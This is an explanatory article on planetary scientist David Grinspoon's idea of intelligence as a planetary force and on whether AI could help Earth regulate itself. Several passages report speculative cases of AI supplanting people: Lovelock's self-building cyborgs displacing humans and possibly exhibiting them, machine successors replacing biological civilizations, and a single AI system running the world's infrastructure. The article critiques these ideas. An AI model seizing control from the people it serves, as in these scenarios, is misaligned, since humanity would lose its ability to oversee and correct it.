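# David Grinspoon on artificial intelligence and machine minds in planetary evolution

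## Grinspoon's account of intelligence as a force in Earth's history

David Grinspoon is an American planetary scientist and astrobiologist who studies the possibilities for life on Earth and elsewhere. He argues that intelligence can become a lasting part of how a planet works, as life did billions of years ago, and that humanity has started such a change on Earth without knowing how to manage it. Only a small part of his writing is about artificial intelligence, but his standard for what counts as intelligence applies to machines as readily as to people.

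Grinspoon published *Lonely Planets*, a book on the idea of alien life, in 2003. In 2012 and 2013 he was the first holder of the joint NASA and Library of Congress chair in astrobiology, where he researched and wrote *Earth in Human Hands* (Library of Congress, 2025). That book, published in 2016, is the main statement of the views described here. He was NASA's Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy from 2023 to 2025, according to the Wikipedia entry *David Grinspoon*. Georgetown University's *David Grinspoon* page lists him as an adjunct professor, a scientist at the Planetary Science Institute and a member of the science team for DAVINCI, an upcoming NASA mission to Venus.

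### Four kinds of planetary change

Grinspoon sorts planetary changes by cause into four kinds, which the book numbers from first to fourth. In a lecture covered by Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017), he called them random, biological, inadvertent and intentional.

Random change comes from physical events that no organism causes. An asteroid strike is the classic example, and a review of *Earth in Human Hands* in The Space Review adds volcanic eruptions.

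Biological change is caused by living things without knowing their effect. About 2.5 billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes called cyanobacteria began to flood the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to most species then alive. The oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and Earth froze over until volcanoes released enough carbon dioxide to thaw it. Grinspoon often returns to this episode because it shows that humans are not the first species to disrupt the whole planet, and because complex animals and plants later flourished in the oxygen.

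Inadvertent change is a by-product of technology. People burn fuel to travel and run factories, and the carbon dioxide warms the climate. The website Globaia, in a summary of the book, gives the example of highway drivers. Each driver solves the local problem of getting from one place to another, but none controls the sum of billions of such trips.

Grinspoon's main example of intentional change is the repair of the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, scientists studying Venus realized that chlorine destroys ozone. Others then saw that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine high in Earth's atmosphere. A long public fight followed, in which some people called the idea a hoax. Governments still agreed to the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers switched to other chemicals, and the layer began to recover,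 though in 2017 Grinspoon expected full recovery to take about fifty more years. He calls the episode an existence proof, and it does show that a civilization can notice and reverse damage it has caused. But one success is much weaker evidence of how often that will happen, and Grinspoon grants that global warming will in some ways be harder to fix.

Grinspoon defines intentional change broadly. In Tillman's Space.com interview, *Earth in Human Hands*, he included reforestation and the Paris climate agreement along with asteroid deflection and the prevention of a future ice age. He opposed spraying material into the stratosphere to dim the sun, arguing that nobody yet knows enough to do it safely. In his book, he describes the right attitude as that of "apprentice planetary engineers" who ease off harmful habits, take the steps they know to be safe, and study the system before they try anything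 stronger.

Grinspoon does not count a change as intentional just because people know they are causing it. Scientists have understood for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet, yet he still classes present warming as inadvertent. For the change to be intentional, that knowledge must guide what billions of people do. In *We're at the controls on planet Earth, but we're not in control* (2016), an excerpt from the book in the Washington Post, he writes that humanity has global influence but no means of global self-control. He calls this gap the basic dilemma of the Anthropocene, the proposed epoch of Earth history in which human activity is a main force of global change. He compares humanity to a person who wakes up at the wheel of a speeding truck, with everything they love inside, and has never learned to drive.

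The image of a single driver fits humanity poorly. Critics of the Anthropocene idea object that talk of "humanity" hides who did the damage, since rich countries burned most of the fossil fuel and poor countries face the greatest risk. When the writer Geoffrey Holland raised the question of a shared human identity in Holland (2018), *Planetary Stewardship in the Anthropocene*, Grinspoon called this criticism valid but kept the species-level view as well, because the damage is global and the response must be too. His answer leaves a practical difficulty: self-control on a planetary scale needs some body or arrangement that can exercise it, and few exist apart from treaties such as the Montreal Protocol.

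### A possible fifth eon

Geologists divide Earth's history into spans of very different lengths. An epoch lasts a few million years, according to *Welcome to the Sapiezoic*, the blogger Jon Udell's account of a Grinspoon talk. An eon lasts on the order of a billion years, and there have been only four. Most of the argument over the Anthropocene is about when the epoch began. In his 2016 Scientific American essay, *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?*, Grinspoon is more interested in how it will end and whether it might be the start of a fifth eon.

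He makes the case by comparison with the three earlier boundaries between eons, which Grinspoon (2017) dated in *Earth in Human Hands*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. About 4 billion years ago the hellish Hadean gave way to the Archean, and simple life began. The Proterozoic opened 2.5 billion years ago with the oxygen from cyanobacteria, which he describes as the moment when life took over the planet. The Phanerozoic, the present eon, began 542 million years ago with the spread of complex plants and animals. Each boundary permanently changed the relationship between life and the planet. At least the last two changes would have been visible to a distant astronomer, who could have seen the atmosphere go out of balance in the Proterozoic and, later, forest fires glowing on the night side, a sign that there was now plant matter to burn. Today the same observer would see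 lit cities and spacecraft leaving for other planets.

Grinspoon calls the possible new eon the Sapiezoic, from "wise life". In it, thinking and the human actions that result from it would become a regular part of how the planet works. His comparison draws on the Gaia hypothesis, which Science Friday summarizes as the proposal that life and Earth form a single, self-regulating living system. Grinspoon takes from it the point that life is so involved in Earth's cycles that nobody can fully separate the living parts from the rest. He says life may have originated on Venus and Mars, but they never had a Gaia. Publishers Weekly thought he overplayed the metaphor of Earth as a sentient being, though his argument about eons depends only on the weaker claim that life became a working part of the planet.

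The contrast with Venus and Mars matters because life can begin on a planet without becoming a permanent part of it. A technological species can likewise appear and vanish, leaving the planet much as it was before. In the essay, Grinspoon suggests that astronomers may one day find three kinds of worlds: dead, living and sapient. He counts Earth as sapient and allows that it may be the only such world in the universe, but he leaves open whether its people will endure.

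The Sapiezoic is therefore a possibility that nobody alive can confirm. Grinspoon writes that an epoch becomes an eon only if it lasts for hundreds of millions of years, and for this one to last that long, people or their successors would have to survive too. The essay mentions only people, but the question of whether machines could carry on their work comes up elsewhere in his writing and talks. He also expects difficulties along the way, and told Holland that a good Anthropocene may arrive only after some period of catastrophe.

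Grinspoon gives two reasons for hope. One is that humans, unlike cyanobacteria, can know what they are doing, which makes humanity the first geological force aware of its own influence. The other is that humans have survived disasters before by changing how they live. By his account, the species was down to a few hundred individuals about 190,000 years ago and survived by cooperating more widely and getting better at passing on skills.

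Control plainly requires awareness, and the argument from awareness is sound but limited. The argument from past escapes is weaker. Any species able to look back on its history will have survived every crisis so far, whatever its odds were. The cooperation that saved a few hundred people also took place in groups where everyone could know everyone else, whereas the present problem involves billions of strangers.

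If the transition succeeded, Earth would become what Grinspoon calls Terra Sapiens, or "Wise Earth", a planet whose civilization manages its own global influence deliberately and well, for the benefit of other species as well as its own. The term refers to the planet's condition rather than to a span of time, as Sapiezoic does. In *The Emergence of Planetary Intelligence*, a lecture at Dartmouth College, Grinspoon (2018) described the task as becoming a long-term stabilizing factor on the planet. He said this would require a deep understanding of nature, including human nature, and "both technical and spiritual progress".

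### What he means by true intelligence

In the interview with Tillman, Grinspoon proposed defining true intelligence, or planetary intelligence, as a species' ability to avoid wiping itself out and to use its technology in a way that is likely to last. By this standard, he said, "it's not obvious that we have intelligence on Earth yet", though people can glimpse it. He does not dispute that humans are intelligent by the usual measures, such as building technology and cities. His 2022 paper with Adam Frank and Sara Walker gives "planetary intelligence" a more technical meaning.

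Grinspoon's definition requires the use of knowledge to prolong one's lifetime, so survival alone does not satisfy it. Cyanobacteria have lasted for billions of years, but they have no knowledge to use. The definition also does not seem to require actual survival in every case. Grinspoon speaks of a way of living that is likely to last, so a careful civilization that died in an unforeseeable cosmic accident could still have qualified.

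The same ability includes a species' control over itself. In a passage quoted by the website Centauri Dreams, the book describes planetary intelligence as "thoughtful control over one's self" and an escape from mindless drives to multiply and expand. These drives made sense when organisms had room to spare, but they become a trap on a finite planet, so a species has to be able to examine them and drop those that no longer serve it.

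It follows that great skill at solving problems is not enough, and Grinspoon says so outright about people. In the Washington Post excerpt, he blames the "great restless cleverness of our species" for humanity's predicament and notes the paradox that the danger comes during, and largely because of, unmatched scientific progress. Globaia's summary distinguishes cleverness, which solves problems by invention, from wisdom, which brings awareness of the consequences into one's actions.

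The same conclusion follows for machines from his framework, though he did not draw it in these discussions of true intelligence. A machine that could solve any engineering problem would still add to inadvertent change if its owners asked it for cheaper ways to extract oil, and it would do so faster than human engineers could. Its skill would count towards true intelligence only as part of a civilization that used the skill to keep itself and its planet going. According to the Kirkus review of *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon considers handing some of the thinking over to machines, and also a more modest arrangement in which faster, better-connected machines work together with better-connected people. Under his definition, either arrangement would also have to help sustain civilization and the planet to count towards true intelligence.

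More skill might not settle some of the questions Grinspoon leaves open. If people stop the mass extinction they are now in danger of causing, they must then decide what rate of extinction to aim for. A rate of zero would be a massive intervention in natural history, and any other rate means letting some species die out. Grinspoon told Tillman that he had no answer to this question. He also asks what temperature people should keep Earth at and how many people the planet should hold. People could use a better climate model, or a better machine to run it, to predict what each choice would lead to, but they would still have to choose.

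The obvious objection is that Grinspoon is not describing intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is an ability to learn, reason and solve problems. A person can have a great deal of that ability and still act ruinously. What he describes sounds more like wisdom, or simply a talent for survival. The ordinary sense lets us ask whether intelligence endangers the species that has it. *Gaia as Solaris* (2022), a paper on how biospheres evolve, discusses George G. Simpson's 1964 suggestion that intelligence of the human type might be harmful to a species in the long run. It argues that the danger lies in intelligence coupled with other human traits, such as aggression, territoriality and tribal preference, which humans owe to their particular evolutionary past. A species with a better inborn talent for coordination might run far less risk of destroying itself.

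Evidence could count for or against Simpson's suggestion. Under Grinspoon's definition, however, the suggestion cannot be stated, because a species that destroyed itself would never have been truly intelligent. Grinspoon himself needs the ordinary sense of "intelligence" when he asks, as he did at the Long Now Foundation, whether civilization is adaptive or a dead end.

His reason for the definition comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where how long a civilization lasts largely determines whether anyone will find it. The number of civilizations in existence at any moment is, on average, the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. In an invented example, if one arises in the galaxy every thousand years and each survives for 500 years, the average number in existence is one half. If just one in a hundred survives for 100 million years instead, the average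 rises to about a thousand. Nearly all of those are long-lived, so any civilization an astronomer found would almost certainly be one that had learned to last. Grinspoon suspects that some species make the leap to a very long life while the others soon disappear, and he reserves the word "intelligent" for those that make the leap.

This is a good reason to care about the distinction, but a much weaker reason to call one side of it "intelligence", since "long-lived civilization" would serve a search just as well. Grinspoon partly concedes this, because he calls his version another reasonable definition and "a kind of intelligence", and does not say that the ordinary definition is mistaken. Readers who prefer to call the quality wisdom can do so without losing anything of substance. The underlying claim is that a species or a machine can acquire the power to change a planet without the ability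 to govern that power.

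## Whether AI could help a planet regulate itself

Grinspoon's most technical account of what governing such power would take is *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), which he wrote with the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the physicist Sara Walker. The paper defines planetary intelligence as the acquisition and application of collective knowledge at planetary scale, once that knowledge has become part of how the planet's connected systems (air, water, ice, rock and living things) work. A widely read climate report would not qualify if nobody acted on it.

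### Four stages and five properties

The paper divides the history of an inhabited planet into four stages. In an immature biosphere, such as Earth's during the Archean, life exists but has little effect on the air and oceans. In a mature biosphere, which Earth developed around the start of the Proterozoic, life alters the whole planet, and some of the resulting feedbacks may help keep it habitable.

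The present stage is an immature technosphere. The technosphere is the total activity of technology on a planet, and Peter Haff, who proposed the term, included bureaucracies and transport networks as well as machines. It is immature while technology pushes the planet into new states whether or not civilization can survive them. In the fourth stage, a mature technosphere, a civilization has deliberately adjusted its technology so that both it and the biosphere can last.

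Frank and colleagues also list five properties that a planet should have to be considered intelligent. The first is emergence, in which the whole behaves in ways its parts do not and shapes the parts in return. The second is a flow of information through the networks that link life, technology and the rest of the planet. The third is that this information means something to the system that uses it. For example, a sugar gradient in water has a slope that anyone could compute, but it means nothing until a bacterium senses it and swims towards the sugar.

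The fourth property is that the planet forms a complex adaptive system, in which many semi-independent parts interact to produce patterns that influence those parts. Such systems have boundaries that respond to signals, as a cell membrane does. The fifth is autopoiesis, a system's ability to produce and maintain itself. A living cell, for example, constantly rebuilds the machinery that keeps it alive.

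Today's civilization largely has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, because it degrades the stable conditions it depends on. Frank and colleagues therefore rank present-day Earth below a mature biosphere, despite its computers and satellites. In *Can a planet have a mind of its own?*, Frank told the University of Rochester that Earth has intelligence but not planetary intelligence. The ranking comes from a schematic chart, so it is a judgment rather than a measurement. It also compares a technosphere a few centuries old with a biosphere that had hundreds of millions of years to stabilize.

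Frank and colleagues call the ozone treaty, Grinspoon's favourite success, only a "nascent" case because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally, even though they coordinated the response worldwide. They also speculate that the ozone layer is a simple membrane, which living things maintain by producing oxygen and which filters incoming sunlight. They see early work on asteroid defence as an attempt to build another boundary, with large asteroids as the signal.

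### Whether "cognition" is only a metaphor

Some readers deny that any of this is intelligence. In *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, Briggs argues that a slime mould in a maze only follows something like an algorithm, and that insects and people act individually even when a pattern results. He writes that intelligence must be directed, which emergent patterns are not, and that nobody can make an abacus think by adding beads. He accepts emergence as a metaphor but thinks it explains nothing, since it only names what needs explaining.

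Frank and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They grant that people usually reserve "knowledge" and "cognition" for individuals, and say they are stretching the words on purpose. They start from Sara Shettleworth's broad definition of cognition as the mechanisms by which animals take in, process, store and act on information. Bacteria sense chemicals, signal to one another and show forms of memory and learning, so by a similar test they have some cognition too. On a living planet, a change in oxygen sets off responses across the biosphere, which Frank and colleagues treat as information in use, whereas on a lifeless planet the oxygen level may rise and fall without being a signal to anything.

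In *The new science of 'planetary intelligence'*, Paulson quotes Frank as saying, "We don't mean consciousness. It's not like the Earth is awake." In the same interview, Frank called the paper speculative and said that a mature biosphere has "a sentience in some sense", which encourages the interpretation he had just rejected.

The reply answers the charge that they believe in a conscious planet, but it is weaker against Briggs's demand for direction, because a definition this broad nearly includes a thermostat. That problem mostly concerns the biosphere, however. In a mature technosphere, people or other thinking beings would direct the feedbacks on purpose, so at least some of the parts would be intelligent in the ordinary sense.

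### Two passing remarks about AI

Frank and colleagues mention AI twice in the paper. They argue that a lasting civilization needs an intentional loop, in which it uses knowledge of its effects on the planet to change its behaviour. In parentheses, they add that this loop is "perhaps mediated by artificial intelligence" as human systems become more integrated. Elsewhere they discuss human computation, in which people serve as computing elements in a larger information-processing system, and give wiki editing and human-assisted AI as examples.

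Neither remark goes further than that. They come from a three-author paper published before chatbots were in wide use, so they are poor evidence of what Grinspoon himself thinks about AI today. He still speaks about planetary intelligence. The programme for his June 2026 talk at SXSW London, *Can a Planet be Intelligent?*, raises the question of whether humanity might become the first civilization to manage a planet consciously, but does not mention AI.

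Other writers have given AI a larger role. In *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, Turner (2025) argues that limits on existing technology will not be enough, and that people also need new technology to gather, combine and act on vast amounts of data. Globaia treats AI as one of the means of building a mature technosphere, and wants that technosphere to protect sentient beings "both biological and artificial". *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a worldwide prediction system that would model Earth and its societies, anticipate possible futures and feed the results back into collective decisions.

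*Save 2050* comes closest to the loop that Frank and colleagues describe. But a better forecast helps only if some institution acts on it, and that last step has mostly been missing with global warming.

### Whether an AI could manage the planet

One solution would be to let an AI system take that step itself. Frank and colleagues do not discuss this, but they say a benevolent dictator would arguably not count as a planetary intelligence, because the control would be local. They want the means of self-management to be collective and global. Any implication for AI is an inference from their criteria.

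If a single AI system ran the world's power grids, fisheries and factories, the planet would not be regulating itself, even if the system ran them well and its hardware filled data centres on every continent. The decisions would still come from one source, as they would under a dictator. Thousands of copies of the system would probably not qualify either if one company had given them all the same goals.

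A distributed arrangement would have a better chance. Many AI systems with different owners could exchange information with one another, people and sensors, under rules that constrained them all. This would be much more like a complex adaptive system, which needs no central authority. Irina Romanovskaya extends the partnership to other species in a 2023 paper, whose abstract Cowing (2026) reproduces in *Planetary Biotechnospheres, Biotechnosignatures and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. She imagines intelligent technology working with living things, including engineered ones, to monitor and restore a planet's environment.

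Distributing decisions among many decision-makers would not be enough. Frank and colleagues rate the ozone treaty lower because its many decision-makers each decided locally. They require decisions that arise from the interaction of the parts and then shape what the parts do, which rules out both a single ruler and a crowd of separate ones. They cite research on democracies as complex adaptive systems, but give no test for when a set of negotiating governments or machines has become a collective mind. Without such a test, nobody could say whether a particular network of AI systems qualified.

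Much of the hardware for a distributed system already exists. In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton describes the world's satellites, cables and computers as an emerging intelligence that is both machine and human, and credits it with making climate change knowable. He also observes that its main commercial use today is to model individual people and predict their next impulse. At an Arizona State University meeting on planetary intelligence in the age of AI, which Frank described in Big Think, the ethicist Fred Simmons argued that global markets and politics already amount to planetary thinking but lack wisdom because they cannot take a long-term view of the biosphere. AI systems that served those markets would have the same fault.

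Autopoiesis, or self-maintenance, is a further condition. Present AI depends on miners, chip factories and power stations, and could not rebuild itself if these stopped. This does not rule AI out, because the technosphere has to maintain itself only as a whole. But an AI manager would have to look after the people and industries that kept it running, or replace them.

An AI manager would also have to decide whose wishes to follow. Frank and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which they take to show that no procedure can derive a group's ranking of options from its members' rankings. The theorem applies only to three or more options and to rules that must handle any set of preferences, respect unanimous choices and compare two options without regard to the others. The only rule that always meets these conditions and gives a consistent ranking is one that copies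 a single person's preferences. A machine could apply a voting rule faster than a parliament, but it would still have to give up one of the conditions or follow one person's preferences.

### Growth, damage and the time to respond

The paper also includes a simple mathematical argument about whether a civilization outruns its planet. It uses a ratio, written γ (gamma), that compares how long a population takes to grow with how long it takes to damage the climate:

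γ = growth time ÷ climate time = (S × P × N) ÷ (B × ΔT)

S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces in a year, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the natural growth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the warming the civilization can tolerate.

The formula comes from a model in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021), which defines the growth time as 1 ÷ B and the climate time as how long a full-sized population would take to warm the planet by ΔT. The 2022 paper describes S as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but the units cancel only if S is the warming per unit of added gas, as it is in the model. In a hypothetical example, a population that grows by 1 percent a year has a growth time of 100 years. If it would reach its tolerable warming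 in 50 years at full size, γ is 100 ÷ 50, or 2.

When γ is well above 1, warming stops the population from growing long before it reaches the planet's limit. For Earth, Savitch and colleagues found a best-fitting value of 1.94, assuming that civilization can tolerate 5 degrees Celsius of warming. Their model matches the past two centuries of population and temperature well, though they adjusted the growth and emission rates to fit that record.

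Frank and colleagues show one run of this model for a planet like Earth, starting from conditions in 1850. Burning fuel raises the birth rate, while warming raises the death rate in proportion to the square of the temperature change. The population grows exponentially until a climate-driven Anthropocene begins around the year 2800, then falls by half within three centuries. The date is not a forecast, since the real Anthropocene is already under way. The run shows that a civilization can grow quickly and then decline within a few generations.

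Savitch and colleagues deliberately left out any response by the civilization, and nothing in their model removes carbon dioxide from the air. The halving is therefore what happens if the civilization does nothing. A mature technosphere would be the missing response.

AI could help or harm. If it helped people halve their emissions per head, Earth's γ would fall from 1.94 to 0.97. If it made energy-hungry goods so cheap that emissions per head doubled, γ would rise to 3.88. Faster growth could also worsen the population decline. Savitch and colleagues found that in worlds like Earth, technology raises the birth rate and brings the population closer to the planet's limit, after which it declines more steeply. Their model ties all energy use to population size, so it could miss a future in which machines used much more energy while the population stayed the same.

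In the model, a civilization with a γ below 1 still declines, although Frank and colleagues treat such a value as the mark of a stable, sustainable civilization. Its population fills the planet before warming limits its growth, but it keeps adding carbon dioxide and then declines, more slowly than it would with a higher γ. The temperature settles only when nobody is left to burn fuel. Halving emissions would therefore delay the decline. To prevent it, AI would have to help cut net emissions to about zero, or help people remove the carbon dioxide they had already released.

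AI might also shorten the delay between noticing damage and repairing it. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a mathematical study of planetary thresholds, offers a small example of the scientific part of this. It used ChatGPT in October 2026 to examine its analysis critically and find inconsistencies in how it treated soft and hard thresholds. Faster checking of this kind should help researchers see a limit before civilization crosses it, but a better model would not necessarily have shortened the long public fight over ozone.

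*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) projects that heat from human activity will push Earth past critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if the planet's energy imbalance stays constant. It proposes adding AI and its heat as a tenth planetary boundary to the nine that researchers already use to mark safe limits for the planet. It argues that AI will either speed up the breach or become the best single means of preventing it, with no moderate course available.

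The emphasis on AI's own heat is hard to accept. All human energy use releases roughly 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, while the planet is gaining about 1 watt per square metre, mainly because of greenhouse gases. AI accounts for only a small share of human energy use. For now, it can do far more harm through the fuel people burn to power it and the growth it makes possible than by warming the air around data centres.

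The companion paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), nevertheless argues for developing AI faster. It compares advanced AI to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, and predicts that such systems will cut the waste heat of the rest of civilization. The comparison works against this claim, because physicists generally hold that a real demon would have to produce at least as much disorder as it removed. AI could still make industry more efficient, but the energy saved would not necessarily exceed the extra energy used. Grinspoon's own advice leaves room for slowing down. The Long Now Foundation (2017) quotes him as calling for "a careful combination of innovation and restraint".

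### Lovelock's machines

James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to take over the planet and thought they would have good reason to look after it. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020) is an adapted extract from his 2019 book *Novacene*, named after the age he believed was beginning. He used "cyborgs" to mean self-sufficient beings, made of engineered materials, that would design and build themselves from today's AI systems. He thought they would soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people.

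Lovelock argued that humans need not fear the cyborgs. The sun's heat threatens machines as well as organisms, and living things help keep Earth cool. He reasoned that the cyborgs would therefore need the organic world, and that the shared need for a cool planet would prevent a war.

Lovelock's argument has two weak points. First, he says that the machines will need organic life "initially at least". If they found another way to cool the planet, such as a sunshade in space, they would lose their reason to keep peace with organic life. Second, having a reason to keep Earth cool does not ensure that anyone will do it. Humans have the same reason and still warm the planet, because each person and company gains from burning fuel while everyone shares the damage. Many competing cyborgs could fail in the same way, however intelligent each of them was.

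Lovelock relies on the machines' self-interest to keep the planet stable, whereas Grinspoon and his co-authors think stability has to come from collective knowledge and deliberate self-control. Lovelock also expects humans to give way to the machines. He hopes that people and the rest of organic life will have a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change, and suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

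The five properties alone would not exclude such a world. None of them mentions humans, so a network of machines that sustained itself and its planet might count as a mature technosphere. Frank and colleagues ask "sustainability for whom?" and call planetary intelligence an ethical question as much as a scientific one, but they do not include an answer in their criteria. Frank came closer to one in his Big Think account of the Arizona meeting, where he wrote that for him and Grinspoon, planetary intelligence means cooperation between a civilization and the rest of the biosphere in which "all boats rise". A planet where machines kept the last humans on display would not meet that standard, even if its climate stayed stable for a billion years.

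## Whether the oldest minds in the universe would be machines

Lovelock expected machines to inherit Earth, and several astronomers think something similar has probably already happened elsewhere. They predict that most intelligence in the universe is post-biological, meaning it runs on machines that descend from living things or have replaced them. Grinspoon also expects the oldest civilizations to be very unlike ours, but he describes how they behave and says little about what they are made of.

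### The case for machine successors

The astronomer and historian Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, makes the fullest case. He starts from the age of the oldest sun-like stars, which formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took five billion years to evolve, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. Dick also thinks some civilizations last a very long time. He expects that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and that a civilization with self-sufficient settlements in space could survive an asteroid impact on its home planet.

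Over such spans, Dick argues, culture changes minds much faster than biology can. His "Intelligence Principle" holds that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", because any society that refuses to improve it will lose out to rivals. The structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can do, so he expects machines to go further. By his estimate, a civilization is biological for about a century after it invents radio and computers, part organism and part machine until about 1,000 years after those inventions, and post-biological from then on.

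Dick concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological, by comparing a biological phase of at most a few thousand years with a lifetime of a billion years. Even if most civilizations ended early, machine civilizations would still outnumber biological ones at any moment, because the few that formed would last so long. But if just as many civilizations lasted a billion years without becoming machines, the two kinds would be about equally common. The argument therefore depends on almost all long-lived civilizations becoming machines.

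Dick offers little support for that step. He admits that nobody has a widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve and that he is extrapolating from present trends. Jaime Green objects in *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, a Daily Beast extract from her 2023 book, that he treats technological change as the whole of cultural evolution, when societies can also advance in the arts or in how they care for their members. Competition might still force a reluctant society to build better minds, but it would put much less pressure on a planet whose people had agreed on limits.

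Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, argues that a society develops AI soon after radio. He points out in Space.com's *Electronic E.T.* that humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945. According to *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), he thinks that any society able to signal across space is at most a few hundred years from handing over to artificial minds, which would outlast it. He therefore suggests that searches concentrating on planets with liquid water may be "chasing a very short-lived prey" (quoted in Edwards, 2010).

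Shostak has to assume that human history is typical, and that a species that invents thinking machines will also give way to them. Progress in AI since 2010 has made the short interval easier to believe, at least for humans, the only known case, but it has not settled whether the makers give way. Caleb Scharf, an astrobiologist whom Green interviewed, also finds it sensible to imagine machine intelligence lasting for millions of years, but he considers a machine era possible, not inevitable.

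The cosmologist Martin Rees puts more weight on how briefly organic intelligence lasts. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he argues that chemistry limits the size and power of brains but not of computers, and that machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then evolve for billions of years. Life on other planets would have evolved on a different timeline from life on Earth, and around an older star it could have a head start of a billion years. Astronomers would therefore be very unlikely to observe aliens in the "brief sliver of time" when they were still organic. If that phase lasted 10,000 years in a billion-year history, the chance of observing it at a random moment would be one in 100,000.

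This argument requires machine minds to last for billions of years, and no machine has come close to that age. *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) reports that the astronomer Michael Garrett has explored the possibility that advanced AI cuts technological civilizations short. That would defeat Rees's argument only if the AI perished too, because an AI that outlived its makers would be the kind of successor Rees expects. Rees also mentions another exception, organic creatures that have "won the battle with death" and could travel between the stars. If such creatures were common, long life would be poor evidence of a machine.

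### Grinspoon's quiet civilizations

Grinspoon approaches the subject through the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times. Many attempts to solve it assume that advanced civilizations use ever more energy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the energy they use, from that of a planet to that of a star or a whole galaxy.

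Grinspoon calls this assumption the "inevitable expansion fallacy". In passages from his 2016 book that appear in Centauri Dreams' *SETI in the Anthropocene* (2016), he compares exponential growth to microbes multiplying in a petri dish. Their numbers follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off as food runs out, and may then crash. He thinks a lasting species must give up exponential growth before it reaches the top of the curve, and will come to value long life over expansion.

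Simple arithmetic supports Grinspoon on exponential growth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 1 percent a year, after about 900 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 3,100 years it would equal the sun's entire output. Growth at such a rate has to end soon on any cosmic timescale, whether the population consists of animals or computers. But Grinspoon has the limits of a planet in mind, and a civilization that can leave its planet has much larger ones. It could stop growing after it had filled a planetary system, or spread slowly from star to star for millions of years.

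Grinspoon rejects growth for its own sake, but he does not want civilizations to stay on their home planets. Centauri Dreams notes that expansion into space plays a major part in his account of long-term survival, and in 2003 he argued that life can outlive its star only if it becomes sentient and comfortable with space travel.

If survivors use energy sparingly, they may be common and still escape notice. In Tillman's Space.com interview, *Earth in Human Hands*, Grinspoon adapts Arthur C. Clarke's remark that the best technology would look like magic, and asks whether really advanced technology might look like nature. He also suggests that astronomers could look for planets that someone has deliberately altered, since a long-lived civilization would probably protect its planet from asteroids and dangerous swings in climate. Such a planet would be a technosignature, a sign of technology detectable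 from another star system.

These two suggestions are in tension, because the better a civilization's work blends into nature, the harder it is to recognize a managed planet. A steady climate would be weak evidence of management, since geology and life can also stabilize a planet. A large amount of a greenhouse gas with no known natural source would be better evidence, though a civilization might use such a gas only if its planet would otherwise freeze. Grinspoon says he does not know exactly what a managed planet would look like.

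He is just as cautious about his overall account. "I don't think anybody can know anything about advanced aliens," he told Tillman, and he offered his quiet civilizations as an interesting possibility. In The Planetary Society's *Astrobiologist David Grinspoon on life, the universe and everything* (2022), he called humanity "profoundly ignorant" about life in the universe. Applied strictly, this caution also counts against his claim in the book that successful species have probably all given up expansion.

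A search of Grinspoon's interviews and of published extracts from his books found no remark by him on machine aliens, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) or the singularity, the point at which superhuman machine intelligence would make the future unpredictable. The programme descriptions in *Interviews and Podcasts*, his own list of broadcasts up to 2015, do not mention these subjects either. The full books may discuss them, since he described *Lonely Planets* as speculating on what intelligence might eventually become.

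Grinspoon comes closest to addressing this question in a December 2003 interview, Mullen's *Higher Concepts and Advanced Aliens*, where he discusses "the immortals", beings with billions of years to evolve and develop technology. He thinks they probably exist and might seem like gods to humans, but he does not say whether they have bodies. Dick, writing in the same year, also compared the eventual products of cultural evolution to deities, but he expected them to have passed through a machine stage.

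### Why a detected civilization would probably be old

Grinspoon's point that a search would mostly find long-lived civilizations has a mathematical version, which the 2022 paper on planetary intelligence cites. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, assume that most technological civilizations are short-lived and a few last very long. In their model, a civilization is equally likely to end in any year, however old it is. If the average lifetime is τ (tau), the probability density of a lifetime L is:

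p(L) = (1 ÷ τ) × e^(−L ÷ τ)

They then assume that the chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to its lifetime, because one that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist when somebody looks. Among detected civilizations, the density becomes:

p(L, if detected) = (L ÷ τ²) × e^(−L ÷ τ)

The average of this second distribution is 2τ. If civilizations lasted 1,000 years on average, the ones astronomers detected would last an average of 2,000 years and be 1,000 years old, on average, when found. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest, where ancient trees might be 1 percent of all the trees that ever live there but 10 percent of those standing on a given day.

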